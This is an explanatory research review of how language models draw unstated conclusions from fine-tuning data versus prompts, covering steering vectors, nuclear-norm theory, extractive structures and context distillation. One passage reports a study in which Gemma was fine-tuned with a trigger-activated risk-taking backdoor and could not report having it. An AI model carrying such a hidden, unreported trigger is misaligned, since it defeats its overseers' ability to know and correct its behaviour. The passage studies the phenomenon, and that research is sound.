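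It helps if the model already knows the entity that links two facts, but fine-tuning can still prevent the model from using that link. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three models of seven or eight billion parameters altered facts about real subjects, such as a new nationality for a person. The models could repeat the new facts at least 97 per cent of the time. But when a question required them to use the new fact to reach another, such as the head of state of the person's new country, they were right only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the original facts.

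Shi found that fine-tuning had trained the models to output the new country's name but had left the old country in the layers that the next step relies on. A training method aimed at those layers raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 per cent. Its training phrases, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by a name, closely resemble the first half of the test questions, which may have helped. But the models never trained on two-hop questions, so they seem to have already been able to reason with the new fact once training had stored it properly. Shi's bridges were all familiar, so the result doesn't show what would happen with Hay.

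### Orderings and rules

Some relations may not require two retrievals. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) trained models on statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then asked about *a* < *c* without repeating the statements in the prompt. They did the same with equality and inclusion. They trained only the embeddings of the new symbols, which are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol inside the model.

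The models mostly did better than chance, though not reliably enough to get every question right. Models can succeed here despite the failure on Russ and Hay, where the statement was also new, because training can arrange the embeddings of ordered items along a line. If *a* is below *b* and *b* is below *c* on that line, then *a* is already below *c*, and the model can compare the two directly. Shaki and colleagues found structure in the embeddings and concluded that most of the reasoning happens during training. No similar arrangement would place Russ next to his wife's birthplace, because spouses and birthplaces don't follow a common order.

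In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) put all the facts and rules in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them. Their puzzles use rules such as "if 0 and 2 are true, then 4 is true" and ask whether a given statement follows. They trained small models from scratch on proofs of up to six steps, and balanced the puzzles to make surface clues, such as the number of rules, less useful for guessing the answer.

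Models with more layers had a smaller gap in performance between answering immediately and writing out a proof, even on larger puzzles and different arrangements of rules. At least for small models on artificial puzzles, more layers therefore let a model do more steps without writing them out, but it still needed written steps for proofs longer than those in training. Training on written proofs also improved immediate answers, by an average of 19 percentage points on proofs of up to six steps and 5 points on longer ones.

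### What written reasoning adds

When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8 per cent of Greenblatt's questions, including four-hop questions that it could rarely answer without writing. Each new token starts another forward pass, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain. Writing also avoids the problem with Hay, because once her name is in the text, the model processes it just as it did in the sentence about her birthplace.

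*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Redwood Research, 2026) measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning. That length has taken about twice as long to double as the equivalent measure for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood attributes most of the improvement in capabilities since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Its analysis predates Astra, which early estimates suggest can complete tasks of up to about 30 minutes without written reasoning, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models.

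Without writing out steps, the strongest current models can often connect well-known facts about familiar things, even when probably nobody has connected them before. Models are less reliable at connecting a new fact to a familiar one. Connecting two new facts about an unfamiliar person is hardest, at least when the facts come from separate documents, but the evidence for that comes mainly from models released in 2024.

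A model that can write out its steps only needs to recall the facts one at a time. Recalling a fact can still be hard when the training data give it in one order and the question requires the other. For example, a model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has no obvious first step to write down, though it could list famous actors and try to recall each one's mother.

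## How does training put an unstated conclusion into the weights?

While GPT-3.5 was learning that City 50337 is Paris, the training algorithm, gradient descent, corrected only the model's predictions of distances and directions. It did this in many small steps, each based on a few documents.

Training can reduce the error on the City 50337 documents in two ways. It can make the model memorise each distance separately, which takes thousands of unrelated changes, or it can make one change that causes the model to process the label as it processes the word "Paris". The pretrained model already encodes roughly how far Paris is from Santiago, Lagos and most other places, so this single change improves all the predictions.

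Gradient descent tends to find the change that helps all the documents because the pushes toward it add up. Suppose each document pushes the weights one unit in a direction that helps only that document, and a tenth of a unit in a direction that helps them all. Over 5,000 documents, the shared pushes add up to 500 units. If the document-specific pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and leave about 71 units, the square root of 5,000. Real training is messier because each push depends on the ones before it. If the shared change makes the rest of the model process the label as it would "Paris", the model can also name the local food, which no training document mentioned.

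### A fixed push towards a concept

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can influence the model by adding a fixed list of the same length, called a steering vector, to one layer's activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning often has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector.

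They used LoRA to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 12B on Locations, Functions and the risky-choice task described earlier. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A part of a layer that used to turn its input *x* into *Wx* now produces *Wx* + *BAx*, and training adjusts only the narrow matrices *B* and *A*. In principle, *BAx* can be different for every token.

To see whether it was, the researchers recorded the added term at 40 tokens. Half came from a training example and half from a passage about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet in 1805. They compared every pair by cosine similarity:

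cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|)

This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Almost all of the 780 pairs had an absolute value close to 1. Training on risky choices or city distances had therefore produced a push along a single line, which the model also applied to naval history. (The absolute value ignores length and sign, so the push could still be stronger at some tokens than others, or even reversed.)

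The researchers then took this direction from the fine-tuned model and added it to the original model. This alone let the model identify the function 3*x* + 2, though less reliably than after fine-tuning. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, with every weight frozen. These vectors did at least as well as LoRA on Locations, Functions and risky choices.

Locations and Functions added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the vector worked much like a new meaning for that name. This supports the Alignment Forum critic's claim that training merely attaches a name to an idea the model already has. The result still explains something surprising, because the documents never identified the idea.

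Some of the vectors have a readable meaning. In the model trained to choose safely, the words the vector favoured most included "cautious" and several words for "reduce" or "lower" in other languages, but also "clarinet". But the vector for Tokyo favoured fragments such as "teger" and "arrer", which have no obvious connection with Tokyo.

Adding the difference between the model's activations for a real concept and those for its code name also works in early layers. But in Functions, the trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from that difference, and they differed from each other when the researchers repeated the training from new random starting points. Apparently, many different vectors can make a model treat a label as a familiar concept, so training doesn't have to find one particular "Paris" direction.

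The evidence is weakest for Locations, the task behind the Paris result. The researchers had some success with Tokyo when they used LoRA to train a single layer near the middle of the model. When they trained every layer, the model learned to answer almost no indirect questions in either Locations or Functions, probably because it overfitted the training data. Limiting training to one layer makes simple solutions, such as a fixed vector, more likely. A fixed vector is a plausible explanation of GPT-3.5's success at Locations, but it isn't established because OpenAI's fine-tuning method isn't public.

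A fourth task involved a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that switches the model's behaviour. Training taught Gemma to take risks when the trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. On new choices of the same kind, the vector produced the right behaviour almost 100 per cent of the time, which is surprising because the vector is the same whether or not the trigger is present. It seems to change which earlier tokens the model attends to, which lets the trigger have an effect. When the researchers restored the original attention settings at the last token, the trigger stopped working.

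However, after training with either LoRA or a steering vector, Gemma could not report that it had a backdoor. Other models had some success reporting theirs in the original experiments by Betley and colleagues. The fixed-vector account therefore explains how a model can acquire a conditional habit, but not how it can learn to describe that habit.

### Filling in a table from few examples

A steering vector works only if the model already has the concept. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model can learn a new connection between facts. For example, the training data might state that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The test is whether the model concludes that Raul speaks French. Unlike the City 50337 documents, these data include an example of the right kind of conclusion, in the statement that Alice speaks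 French.

Their mathematics concerns a model with a single attention layer, the part of a language model that gathers information from earlier tokens. The prompt contains a person *s*, a relation *r* such as "speaks", and an end marker. If the model gives equal attention to the person and the relation, its score for an answer *a* is:

score(*a*) = *W*(*a*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *r*)

Here *W* is a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person and relation.

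A real language model stores this table as the product of two matrices, *W* = *W*ₒ*W*ᵥᵀ. The value matrix *W*ᵥ extracts information from a token, and the output matrix *W*ₒ converts that information into a contribution to the prediction. Theorists often merge the two into one matrix to simplify the analysis, since both versions can represent the same tables if the matrices are large enough.

Huang and colleagues trained both versions on data about 80 people, with four people assigned to each of 20 pairs of a fact and its implication. The data stated the fact about all four people but the implication about only one. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices got the missing implications right.

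Many tables fit the data, and the two versions differ in which one gradient descent favours. In the merged version, it favours the table with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the separate version, it favours a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Singular values measure the strength of each independent pattern in a table. If every column is a multiple of the same column, the table has only one pattern and only one singular value above zero. Gradient descent in the separate version therefore favours tables that reuse a few patterns.

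This preference comes from multiplying two matrices. Gradient descent tends to fit the data while keeping the entries of both matrices small, and the lowest total for a given product is its nuclear norm:

‖*W*‖\* = min ½(‖*W*ₒ‖² + ‖*W*ᵥ‖²), over all pairs with *W*ₒ*W*ᵥᵀ = *W*

The norms on the right are Frobenius norms. A simplified table shows the effect:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
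| Speaks French | 1 | *x* |

The training data fix three entries and leave *x* free. The squared nuclear norm of a table this size is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, which gives 3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|.

| *x* | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 and 0.28 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
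| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when *x* is 0, so the merged version learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm is smallest when *x* is 1, which makes Raul's column a copy of Alice's, so the model predicts that he speaks French.

A few complete examples can be enough for this. With one Alice and four Rauls, the same calculation gives *x* = 0.5, so the model still favours French, but less strongly. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right answer leads every other by at least √(*m*₁ ÷ *m*₂), up to a maximum of 1, where *m*₁ is the number of people whose implication appears in training and *m*₂ is the number whose implication is missing. Even one complete example therefore gives the right answer some lead.

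The theory covers a much simpler system than any working language model. It assumes fixed attention for the separate matrices and describes the weights after very long training. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the smallest nuclear norm, though Huang and colleagues conjecture that it does.

### False conclusions from the same process

The calculation would be the same if the second row of the table were "codes in Java". A model trained on the facts that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java would predict that Raul, who also lives in Paris, codes in Java.

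Huang and colleagues tested this on five language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They invented 100 people and assigned 20 to each of five pairs of facts and implications. The fine-tuning data stated the fact for everyone but the implication for only four people in each group. The researchers then ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them. The score is the expected answer's average rank, with 0 for first place. A model that had learned only which kind of answer fits, such as a programming language after "codes in", would average 2.

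| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

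In 17 of the 20 results for arbitrary pairs, the models scored better than 2, so they tended to extend these links to new people. Huang and colleagues conclude that the same process causes both good generalisation and hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. But every model did best with the real languages, so the models learned true links more readily than false ones. The scores may also overstate how well the models did, because the researchers tried six training speeds for each case and kept the one with the best test result.

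Some of these conclusions are only partly wrong, because they reflect real patterns in the data. Suppose four people born in Brazil all use the same one of five programming languages. If they had chosen at random, all four would match only once in 125 times, so the data do contain a pattern. The mistake is to apply it to everyone else born in Brazil, as though birthplace determined the choice. The mathematics doesn't distinguish a cause from a coincidence, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on a small set of records could accidentally teach it such links.

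The effect also appeared with real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The training data included both facts for half of the people. For the rest, the sport that matched the pairing had an average rank between 0.7 and 3.3, compared with 4.5 if the ten sports were ranked first but in random order. Llama's result varied too much between runs to mean much.

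Fine-tuning can also lead to false answers when the model fails to use a fact it has stored. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that a model can remain unable to retrieve stored facts if fine-tuning covers too few of the relations and phrasings through which pretraining encoded them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model instead adds a conclusion to a fact it has stored.

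### Structures left by pretraining

The models' advantage with real languages suggests that pretraining had already done part of the work. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, offer an account of what that work is. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and can then say which language people speak in his city. They divide the parts of the model involved into three groups:

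- upstream parts, which recognise John Doe in the question and pass his name on in a usable form
- informative parts, where fine-tuning has stored the link from John Doe to Tokyo
- downstream parts, which turn Tokyo into Japanese

Fine-tuning needs to change only the informative parts. Pretraining has already built the others, which Feng and colleagues call extractive structures.

They tested the account on OLMo 7B by freezing some of its 32 layers while it learned new facts. In one set of questions, the new fact came first in the chain, as in the earlier John Doe example. In the other set, it came second. For instance, the model learned that John Doe was mayor of Tokyo and was then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best.

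| Frozen layers | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could repeat the new facts perfectly as long as some layers could change during training, but whether it could reason with a fact depended on which layers stored it. The fact had to be in the earlier layers when another reasoning step followed it, and in the last layers when it was the final step. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* reports a similar division. Models retrieved some fine-tuned facts while processing the name of the person or thing concerned, some at the last token before the answer, and some only by using both routes.

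This helps explain why Shi's models could repeat a person's new nationality while reasoning from the old one. But Balesni and colleagues found with Russ and Hay that storing facts in suitable layers isn't enough. The facts must also be in a form the rest of the model can use.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes an extreme case of a model learning facts in a form it couldn't use to answer questions. The model learned a set of biographies almost perfectly and was then trained on questions and answers about half of the people. It could answer almost no questions about the other half. Adding varied versions of the biographies to the pretraining data improved its performance on these questions, but changing the fine-tuning settings did not.

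Feng and colleagues also propose how extractive structures arise. When a model has learned a fact and is then trained on one of its implications, it can predict the implication either by memorising it or by learning to derive it from the stored fact. A model that learns to derive the implication can do the same with later facts. On this account, a model learns to make inferences only if facts come before their implications in training.

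To test this, researchers randomly assigned animals to cities and invented two verbs, "dax" and "wug." If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger." Models trained on such facts and implications in different orders, then learned new "dax" facts. They inferred the matching animals much better if the earlier training had put the facts first, or mixed facts and implications, than if it had put all the implications first, even though they had learned the training sentences equally well in every order. The same effect appeared in OLMo, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.

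In a further experiment, the researchers measured how OLMo's weights changed while it learned the implications after the facts. They added this change to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When they added the change from training on implications alone, the average rank was 8.38. The first change therefore contained a general way of getting from a city to an animal. It also made the animals for the old cities more likely, so it contained some memorised answers too.

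### What the model must already know

The accounts differ on what the model must already know. Under the fixed-vector account, it must already have the concept and be able to use it in other tasks. The nuclear-norm account requires no prior knowledge, since Huang and colleagues' one-layer model started with none, but the fine-tuning data must include some complete examples. Under the extractive-structures account, a model that knows the concept can still fail to make the inference if earlier training never taught it to get from a stored fact to that kind of conclusion.

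The following table sets out whether each account, taken alone, gives a reason to expect the inference.

| Training data | Fixed vector | Small nuclear norm | Extractive structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues to a familiar concept, no complete examples | Yes | No | Yes, if pretraining taught the next step |
| Invented links, facts and implications mixed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invented links, implications first | No | Yes | No |

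City 50337 belongs in the top row. The nuclear-norm account could cover it if the real cities in the pretraining data count as complete examples, since that data describes both their locations and their food. City 50337 would then be like Raul, with a known location and a blank for food. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but Huang and colleagues prove nothing about this case.

The other two rows are essentially the experiment with "dax" and "wug", and its results fit extractive structures best, because the models could not have had an existing link between Tokyo and tigers, and order made a large difference. The results are only limited evidence against the nuclear-norm account, because its theory assumes that the model trains on all the sentences together. Models trained on the implications first also kept a slight ability to infer the animals. Feng and colleagues attribute this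 to an unknown mechanism, which could be a preference for reusing patterns.

The fixed vector and extractive structures may partly describe the same process. The vector could be what the informative parts add when the model reads a name, and the downstream parts could be the existing circuits that respond to it. Applying Wang and colleagues' cosine test to a model that has learned new "dax" facts would help settle this. If the update at each person's name amounts to adding a fixed vector that the model treats as "Tokyo", the two accounts describe the same process. If the update varies with the surrounding sentence, the fixed vector is probably a special case that appears when training changes very little of the model.

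Recent evidence suggests that what a model can infer after fine-tuning depends on how it represented the relevant facts beforehand, as well as on whether it could recall them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examines whether a model that learns an invented link between Paris and a crab extends it to Munich. Some facts that the model could recall supported such generalisation, while others did not. The best predictor, ahead of recall, was whether the fact was linearly readable before fine-tuning, meaning roughly that a weighted sum of the model's activations could recover it. Testing what a model can recall may therefore be a poor way to find out what it could infer after further training.

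## Do models learn more from the prompt or from training?

Fine-tuning can put an unstated conclusion into a model's weights, but putting the evidence in the prompt is often simpler. Two studies compared these methods and reached opposite results. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 learned hidden facts better from fine-tuning, while in the 2025 study, Gemini 1.5 Flash usually made better inferences from a prompt.

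### Two opposite results

The first comparison comes from a side experiment in *Connecting the Dots*. Besides fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the hidden cities, coins and functions, the researchers tested the original model with 10, 100 or 200 training documents in the prompt before each question. They chose documents relevant to the question, such as comparisons between City 50337 and the world's most populous cities. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

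GPT-3.5 did better on all five tasks after fine-tuning than with the documents in its prompt. With the documents in the prompt, it identified the cities no better than its baseline, whereas after fine-tuning it named them 56 per cent of the time. It also essentially failed on Coins and Parity Learning. It beat its baseline on the two function tasks, but by less than after fine-tuning.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tried to give both methods the same information. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on several datasets, then put the same datasets into the prompt of the original model. Pretraining could not supply the answers, because the data concerned invented people or used invented words:

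- 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", with questions that reverse them
- 69 syllogisms, such as one stating that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, from which it follows that all troff are yomp
- the fictional celebrities from the original reversal-curse experiments
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships between them but nonsense in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives

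The test on celebrities gave the clearest result. The model had to match a description to one of four names. The training data always put the name before the description for the celebrities being tested, but used both orders for others. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it always favoured names that training had taught it to produce after a description.

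The prompt's advantage was smaller on the other datasets. In the articles, it helped most with reversals and syllogisms, and hardly at all with categories that had only one fact in the data. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on the articles' reversals, perhaps because related facts supported them. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact makes it easier to infer that eagles are birds.

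| | GPT-3.5 on hidden facts | Gemini 1.5 Flash on reversals and syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind one answer | Usually several documents, sometimes over a hundred | Usually one or two statements |
| Documents in the prompt | 10 to 200 | The whole dataset, or an eighth of the largest ones |
| Documents for fine-tuning | 6,000 to 96,000 | 69 to 3,600 |
| Written reasoning | None | None |
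| Better method | Fine-tuning | Usually the prompt |

### Why the results differ

GPT-3.5 had enough evidence. Ten rough distances are usually enough to locate a major city, 200 flips are easily enough to tell which side a 70 per cent coin favours, and eight suitable sums determine all eight variables in Parity Learning. The model improved little or not at all between 10 and 200 documents, so it apparently used that evidence poorly.

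Learning from the prompt was difficult because of the calculation required. Locating a city means finding where several circles on a globe cross, and judging a coin means keeping a tally of its flips. A person would do either on paper, but GPT-3.5 had to do it without writing anything down. Fine-tuning spreads the work over many updates, each of which can move the weights slightly towards the hidden fact.

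Gemini couldn't write out its reasoning either, because the researchers only compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. But those answers followed from statements in the prompt in just a step or two, so Gemini needed much less calculation. The ban on chain of thought therefore hurt learning from the prompt much more in the first study than in the second.

The number of examples matters too. Lampinen and colleagues also taught Gemini an invented version of calculus, in which *b*ˣ becomes *x*ᵇ and a sine becomes a "meep". Putting the examples in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning when there were few of them. With more examples, results from fine-tuning improved while those from the prompt stayed about the same. This fits the first study, where extra documents in the prompt made little difference and the fine-tuned models had thousands to learn from. Treutlein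 and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their tasks to demonstrate learning from fine-tuning and did not optimise the prompts.

Stronger models learn more from a prompt. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 when the distances were in the prompt, but still worse than fine-tuning. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on some questions, including syllogisms, with the information in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The larger version had a near-perfect score on the celebrities, but the score dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. A leading 2026 model that could reason in writing about the distances would probably do far better than GPT-3.5, but neither study tested this.

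GPT-3.5 probably inferred that the city was Paris during fine-tuning. It might instead have memorised the distances and worked out the city only when asked, but this is unlikely because the original model couldn't work it out with the distances in its prompt.

### Teaching a model without the text

Keeping a long document in the prompt takes a lot of computing resources, and some documents don't fit. Fine-tuning the model on the document instead mainly teaches it to recite the text. *Cartridges* describes an attempt to store a company's annual report by training on its text. The model could then reproduce the report almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions about it.

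*Cartridges* and *SIEVE* instead use context distillation, in which one copy of a model (the teacher) has the relevant text in its prompt and another copy (the student) does not. The teacher generates questions and answers about the text, and training adjusts the student until its predictions resemble the teacher's.

The training target is the teacher's whole probability distribution for each token, or its most likely tokens. If *P* is the teacher's distribution and *Q* is the student's, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

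*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × ln(*P*(*w*) ÷ *Q*(*w*)), summed over every possible next token *w*

Suppose the answer so far is "The dog has bitten the". The teacher, with the Kalamang example in its context, gives "fish" a probability of 0.9 and "postman" 0.1. The student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 4.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.125, or about 1.15, and it falls to zero when the two distributions match. Ordinary training would give the student only the next word, "fish", while the full distribution also includes the probabilities the teacher assigned to that word and its alternatives. In *Cartridges*, training on the full distribution raised the Kalamang score by more than eight chrF points over ordinary training on the same questions and answers.

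Training works better when the source text is kept out of the student's prompt. *New News* (2025) found that models learned almost nothing from training when the source text came before each example, probably because a model can predict the answer from its prompt, which leaves little error for training to correct. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a milder form of this problem occurs when several versions of a fact appear in one training document. Their models learned more when each sentence was a separate example.

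### Kalamang in a compact store

As a model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers for every token at each layer. One list, the key, helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the other, the value, contains the information they receive. Together these lists form the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the prompt. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes.

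A cartridge is a much smaller cache that replaces the document. It starts as the keys and values for the text's opening tokens, which are then adjusted by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. To produce the training data, a program picks a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens. The model writes a question or request about the passage, then responds to it with the passage still in its context. The program varies the instructions to get different kinds of requests, such as summaries, factual questions, practical uses and creative tasks. On Kalamang, varying the instructions raised the score from 24.1 chrF with a single general instruction to 32.0.

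The Kalamang experiment tested how well a Llama model with eight billion parameters translated Kalamang into English. The typesetting source of the grammar is 484,000 tokens long, nearly four times the model's context window, but the program could still train a cartridge on it one passage at a time. The cartridge beat a prompt containing the first 130,000 tokens by 11 points. That is a weak test of storage against prompting, because the prompt was missing about three-quarters of the book. A fairer comparison used a prompt containing the shortened version of about 60,000 tokens, from which people had removed material irrelevant to translation. The cartridge roughly matched that prompt and took up much less memory.

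Training a cartridge to match the prompt took about half an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, which makes sense only if many people will ask about the same document. Storing the text in LoRA weights instead scored 4.5 points lower on Kalamang with the same amount of memory. It also did more damage to unrelated knowledge. At the largest memory sizes compared, accuracy on a general knowledge test was 45 per cent with LoRA and 54 per cent with a cartridge.

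### Kalamang in the weights

*SIEVE*, published in April 2026, puts the text into the model's ordinary weights. It needs only the text and three sample questions, which mainly show the format. A model first divides the text into separate rules or facts, then repeatedly selects a few and writes a question they apply to. In most tasks, it also checks every rule against the new question and keeps only those needed for the answer. The teacher then answers with only these rules in its context.

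This selection helped most clearly in a shopping task with 30 discount rules. Qwen3-8B scored 36 per cent after training with a teacher that was shown only the applicable rules, and 30 per cent when the teacher was shown every rule. The trained model, with no rules in its prompt, also beat the original model with the full list. This is possible because someone had already narrowed down the rules, and the Zhuang experiments showed that finding the right rule is hard for a model.

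On Kalamang, the researchers skipped the final check because a model that doesn't know the language can hardly write questions that need more than the selected material. Training on 16,000 generated examples raised Qwen3-8B's score for translation into English from 15.9 chrF with no materials to 24.5. Their own cartridge, made with the same number of examples, reached 19.1.

This doesn't show that storing a grammar in the weights works better than keeping it in the prompt. *Cartridges* reports scores above 33 for its own method, with a different model and different training data. *SIEVE* also gives conflicting accounts of how its result compares with keeping the text in the prompt, first reporting a match and then reporting that both trained versions fell short. The prompt was at a disadvantage because the 50,000 tokens of material exceeded Qwen's normal context window, which the researchers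 had to extend. A score of 24.5 is also low. The much smaller model that Šnajdr and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored 38 with its materials in the prompt, although those materials were different.

Distillation also depends on a competent teacher. If a model can't use a text in its prompt, its own answers are poor training data. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored only 4.5 per cent on the shopping task with the rules in its prompt, and 3.4 per cent after training.

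### Why restatements help

Lampinen and colleagues used what models can infer from a prompt to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model write out what followed from each training sentence. They also gave it the full dataset and asked it to list everything that followed from a particular document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences did about as well as putting the data in the prompt on the celebrity data, and better in many other cases. Adding the inferences also helped the smaller Gemini model.

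Training on a restatement gives the model practice in using a fact in a new way. If the original sentence puts Daphne Barrington's name before her film, training on "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" teaches the model to go from the film to her name. A model can easily write this restatement when the original is in its prompt, so training on the generated text transfers an ability it already has in context into its weights.

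Restatements can also connect documents. One article might say that gruds are abmes, and another that abmes are rony. With both articles in its prompt, a model can write that gruds are rony. After training on that sentence, it can answer a question about gruds by recalling one fact, instead of combining two in a forward pass as it had to with Russ and Hay.

But the generated text can't cover everything. The 2,200 articles form about 2.4 million pairs, and some conclusions require three or more articles. Most pairs probably imply nothing of interest, but a program must select which conclusions to write down before anyone asks a question, and any it leaves out remain implicit.

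The method worked less well for the invented calculus. Adding a note before each answer, such as "This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function", helped when there were eight training examples, but adding it after the answer did not. The model may therefore have benefited mainly from writing the note as a short chain of thought during the test, rather than from training on it.

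### More computation on the same evidence

Generated restatements add no new observations. Let *z* be the hidden fact, *D* the original documents and *R* the restatements. If the model that writes *R* has no other information about *z*, then:

*P*(*z* | *D*, *R*) = *P*(*z* | *D*)

Language models benefit from *R* because training on *D* leaves many of its implications hard to retrieve, and the extra computation makes some of them easier to retrieve. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to a person who learns by thinking, without receiving new information. An ideal reasoner who had already worked out everything *D* implied would learn nothing from *R*.

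The equation also implies that a model can become overconfident if it treats rewrites of the same data as independent evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips. A fair coin would land heads at least that often about 17 per cent of the time. If a program rewrites each result in 100 ways, the dataset will contain 700 reports of heads and 300 of tails, and a model that treats them as separate flips will be far too confident that the coin is biased. Reversals and syllogisms avoid this problem because their conclusions follow with certainty.

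Rewording was already part of the hidden-city experiment, so counting its documents exaggerates how much separate evidence the model received.

Restatements do add evidence if they come from a model trained on more material about the subject than the model learning from them. A model trained on other books about Kalamang could add words that aren't in the grammar. *Cartridges* and *SIEVE* avoid this by using the same model, or at least the same model family, as both teacher and student.

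### Evidence in view and evidence in pieces

When all the relevant evidence is in the prompt, the model sees it together with the question. It can compare any statement with any other and, if it may write out its reasoning, return to the text as often as it needs. A model that saw the same statements separately in training had to store each one before it saw the question, and it can answer using only what it can retrieve from that training. Balesni and colleagues observed this difference with Llama, which could combine some pairs of invented facts when they were in its prompt but none when it had learned them from separate documents.

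Written reasoning can narrow the gap if the model can recall the separate pieces of information and write them down. A model fine-tuned on City 50337 could write down its predictions of the city's distances to ten known cities, then use them to work out the city's location. To do this, the model needs a cue for what to recall, such as the city's code name. In Mixture of Functions, the hidden fact had no name, so it would be much less obvious where to start.

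Cartridges are a partial exception, because separately trained cartridges can be placed side by side where a prompt would go. *Cartridges* describes tests with questions that drew on the annual reports of two companies, such as Pepsi and the chip maker AMD. The model gave the reference answers a higher probability with both companies' cartridges than with only one. This is weaker evidence than correct answers, but it suggests that a model can combine separately stored documents more easily when it can use them as it would a prompt.

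Using the prompt requires someone to find the relevant documents first, whereas a model can train on millions of documents without anyone knowing which ones bear on a later question. Putting every document in the prompt doesn't always solve this problem, even when they all fit. Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of their largest datasets in the prompt because the extra text interfered with the model's answers.

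## How much data do these inferences need?

GPT-3.5 trained on 5,045 documents about City 50337 before it could identify the city as Paris. If the documents had given exact distances, three would have been enough to locate the city on a globe. A fair comparison has to allow for noise, repetition and what the learner already knows, so we can't conclude from this gap alone that the model learns very slowly.

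### The least evidence that could suffice

The 5,045 documents contain less information than their number suggests. Each comparison appears in five wordings, so there are only 1,009 different facts.

The random errors and rounding give each distance a standard deviation, σ, of about 120 kilometres. If the reference cities lie in evenly spread directions, fitting a location to *n* such distances leaves a typical error, both north to south and east to west, of about:

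σ × √(2 ÷ *n*)

The 2 is there because a single distance limits the location only along the line to the reference city. Ten distances leave an error of about 54 kilometres, and 500 leave about 8. No other major city is within 54 kilometres of Paris, so ten noisy distances are normally enough to identify it if the reader assumes the answer is a major city.

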